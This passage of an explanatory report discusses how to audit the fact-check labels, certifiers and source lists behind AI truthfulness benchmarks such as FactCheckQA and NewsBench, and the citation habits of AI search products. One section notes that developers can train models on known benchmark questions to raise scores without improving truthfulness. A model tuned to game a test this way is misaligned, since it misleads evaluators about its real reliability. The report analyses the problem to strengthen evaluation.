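The researchers acknowledge their reliance on one certifier and on English as limitations. Failing the last two steps also matters less for a research paper than it would for a benchmark that governments were using to choose suppliers. An auditor would want to know whether Google, whose models were being tested, funds the network that certified the publishers.

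The country labels are less useful than they seem because a country's balanced accuracy would be very unreliable even with 100 true-or-false claims. In the usual proportions, only about 12 of those claims would be true. At PaLM-2 S's success rate of 67%, the margin of error on those 12 would be about 27 points.

An auditor could test the label rules in an afternoon. The simplest test is to count all 6,646 mixed verdicts as false, as a strict evaluator might. A program that always answers "no" would have a plain accuracy of 92%, up from 88%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 50%. Real models' scores would probably change, because the models would have to reject half-truths as well as falsehoods.

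Second verdicts are harder to find. One source is the FACTors collection by Altuncu and colleagues, where about 6% of fact-checks (7,327 of 118,112) cover a claim that another organisation also checked. At that rate, about 880 of FactCheckQA's 14,225 true-or-false claims would have a second verdict, and only about 100 of those claims would be true. PaLM-2 S's balanced accuracy would then have a margin of error of about 5 points. A substitution test on these claims could reveal a large change in the ranking, but not whether two models with similar scores had changed places.

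Changing the certifier would achieve little for English-language sources. Altuncu and colleagues found 42 certified fact-checkers that publish in English. Of these, 34 had only the IFCN's certificate, seven had both the IFCN's and the European network's, and one had only the European network's. An auditor who switched from the IFCN's list to the European network's would go from 41 publishers to eight, seven of which were already on the first list. Those seven would still give the same verdicts, so almost any change in a model's score would come from losing the other 34 publishers' claims.

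To test the verdicts themselves, the auditor needs publishers outside both networks, or experts who check a sample from scratch. VERITAS would be a convenient starting point for other languages.

The most recent fact-check in the data is from 30 June 2023, so publishers have had more than three years to change their verdicts. An auditor could write a program to open each link and compare the current verdict with the stored one. But PolitiFact left its withdrawn article about a man-made virus online under an editor's note, so a program that read only the rating might miss the change, and somebody should also read a sample of the pages. A reader who finds a mistake can ask the fact-checker to correct it, but Google's researchers describe no way for the correction to reach their data.

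### Auditing a system without a published list

AI search companies don't publish a list of the sources their products use, so auditors have to infer them from citations. Yang found that OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 67% to their 20 most-cited outlets. Google's models gave 32% to their own top 20, and Perplexity's gave 29%. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, while those from different companies often cited quite different ones. A company's products can therefore have something close to a list of preferred sources, even if nobody wrote one.

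Yang also reports a pronounced liberal bias, with at most 1.2% of any company's news citations going to right-leaning outlets and 15% to 26% going to left-leaning ones. However, a neutral share is hard to define because it could depend on how many outlets of each kind cover the subject, how accurate they are, and which of them block AI companies.

Expert readers can notice problems that ratings miss. In the Icelandic study, five specialists flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Einarsson and colleagues also found that none of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An audit that rated only the cited sources would not have revealed this gap. The service's own archive of vetted articles did much better, and the experts flagged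 its sources only for being out of date. But the articles were from 2011 to 2013, and the model often declined to answer from them, which shows that a short list of good sources can still cover too little.

Auditors may also learn little from an outlet's name about who wrote a page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. This figure is not an error rate, because such pages can be accurate and the detector can be wrong. But it suggests that auditors should sample individual pages as well as count outlets.

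An experiment can show why a model chose a source, which citations cannot. Khan and colleagues have published the code and data for their test of models' source preferences, so an auditor can repeat it on a newer model. They advise testing under conditions close to real use.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the data an auditor needs is private. NewsGuard, which had rated more of the domains than any other rater in the study, let Lin and colleagues publish only five of its ratings as examples. It did not let them publish combined scores that included its data, so they left NewsGuard out of the public version of their scale. They report that including it gives very similar results, but readers without access to the ratings cannot check this.

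Forum AI says the full flowcharts for the neutrality scores in *NewsBench* are proprietary. It explains which types of question the flowcharts distinguish and some of the principles, such as correcting a loaded premise without overcorrecting, but somebody who disputes a score cannot trace the rule that produced it. The paper also omits the weights in its source-quality formula, so outsiders cannot work out how many points a model loses for citing a state-controlled outlet.

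NewsGuard has a reasonable commercial argument for keeping its scores secret, because it pays journalists to rate sites by hand and would have fewer customers if researchers posted every score online. Auditors also need raters to stay in business. But NewsGuard can protect its scores without banning the publication of results derived from them. It allowed Lin and colleagues to publish its correlations with other raters. It could also let an auditor report how many models change rank when the cut-off changes, which would reveal very little about the scores.

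The risk that developers will game a test is a better reason to hide its questions than to hide its rules. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it more truthful in general. *NewsBench* replaces about 500 of its 3,135 prompts every month, which already gives it some protection. An evaluator could keep new questions secret while they are in use, then publish them with their labels so that outsiders could at least audit past scores.

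Publishers can game a rule too, for instance by adding a corrections page that nobody maintains. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a certification scheme started by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, addresses this by making its questions public and having the answers checked. A news outlet answers 130 questions about its practices and can publish the answers as a transparency report. If it wants a certificate, an independent firm then audits it. According to Capacity4dev's *Brochure*, 130 organisations, including media companies and journalists' associations, wrote the standard, and ten certifiers can carry out the audits, so the people who wrote the rules do not decide who passes.

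An evaluator could use the certified outlets as a second list in a substitution test. More than 2,400 outlets in 127 countries take part in the scheme, but an outlet can take part without being certified, so the evaluator would have to check each one's status. CIMA, an American centre that studies aid to independent media, raised doubts about whether such labels can spread worldwide, particularly to developing countries and new democracies. A list of certified outlets could therefore leave out reliable ones that have never applied.

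The scheme also does not evaluate individual articles. This protects editorial freedom and makes the certificate more acceptable to outlets that would resent an outsider judging their reporting. But the certificate, like the IFCN's, does not guarantee that what an outlet publishes is true. InPublishing, a trade magazine, reports that the scheme's founders say Microsoft's search engine Bing uses the certification in its algorithms. If so, the certification may already influence which sources an AI system finds, and an auditor using it as an independent second list would have to allow for that.

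### When a wrong list passes the audit

A list of sources can pass all seven steps and still be wrong. In mid-2020, an evaluator could have published a list of health authorities, found that they agreed with one another and that swapping some for others did not change the ranking, and let anyone appeal. The benchmark might still have penalised a model for saying that Covid-19 was airborne. An auditor can show which sources were chosen and measure how that choice affects the results, but has to examine the evidence on a claim to find out whether the sources are right about it.

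An audit cannot settle which of two lists is better if they produce different rankings, but it makes the question easier to investigate by identifying the claims on which the sources disagree. If two sources contradicted each other on 1% of FactCheckQA's true-or-false claims, experts would have about 140 claims to examine instead of 14,225. They could start with the claims that the models answer differently, since only those affect the gap between models in plain accuracy. They should also examine a random sample of the claims on which the sources agree, because both sources could be wrong about the same claim.
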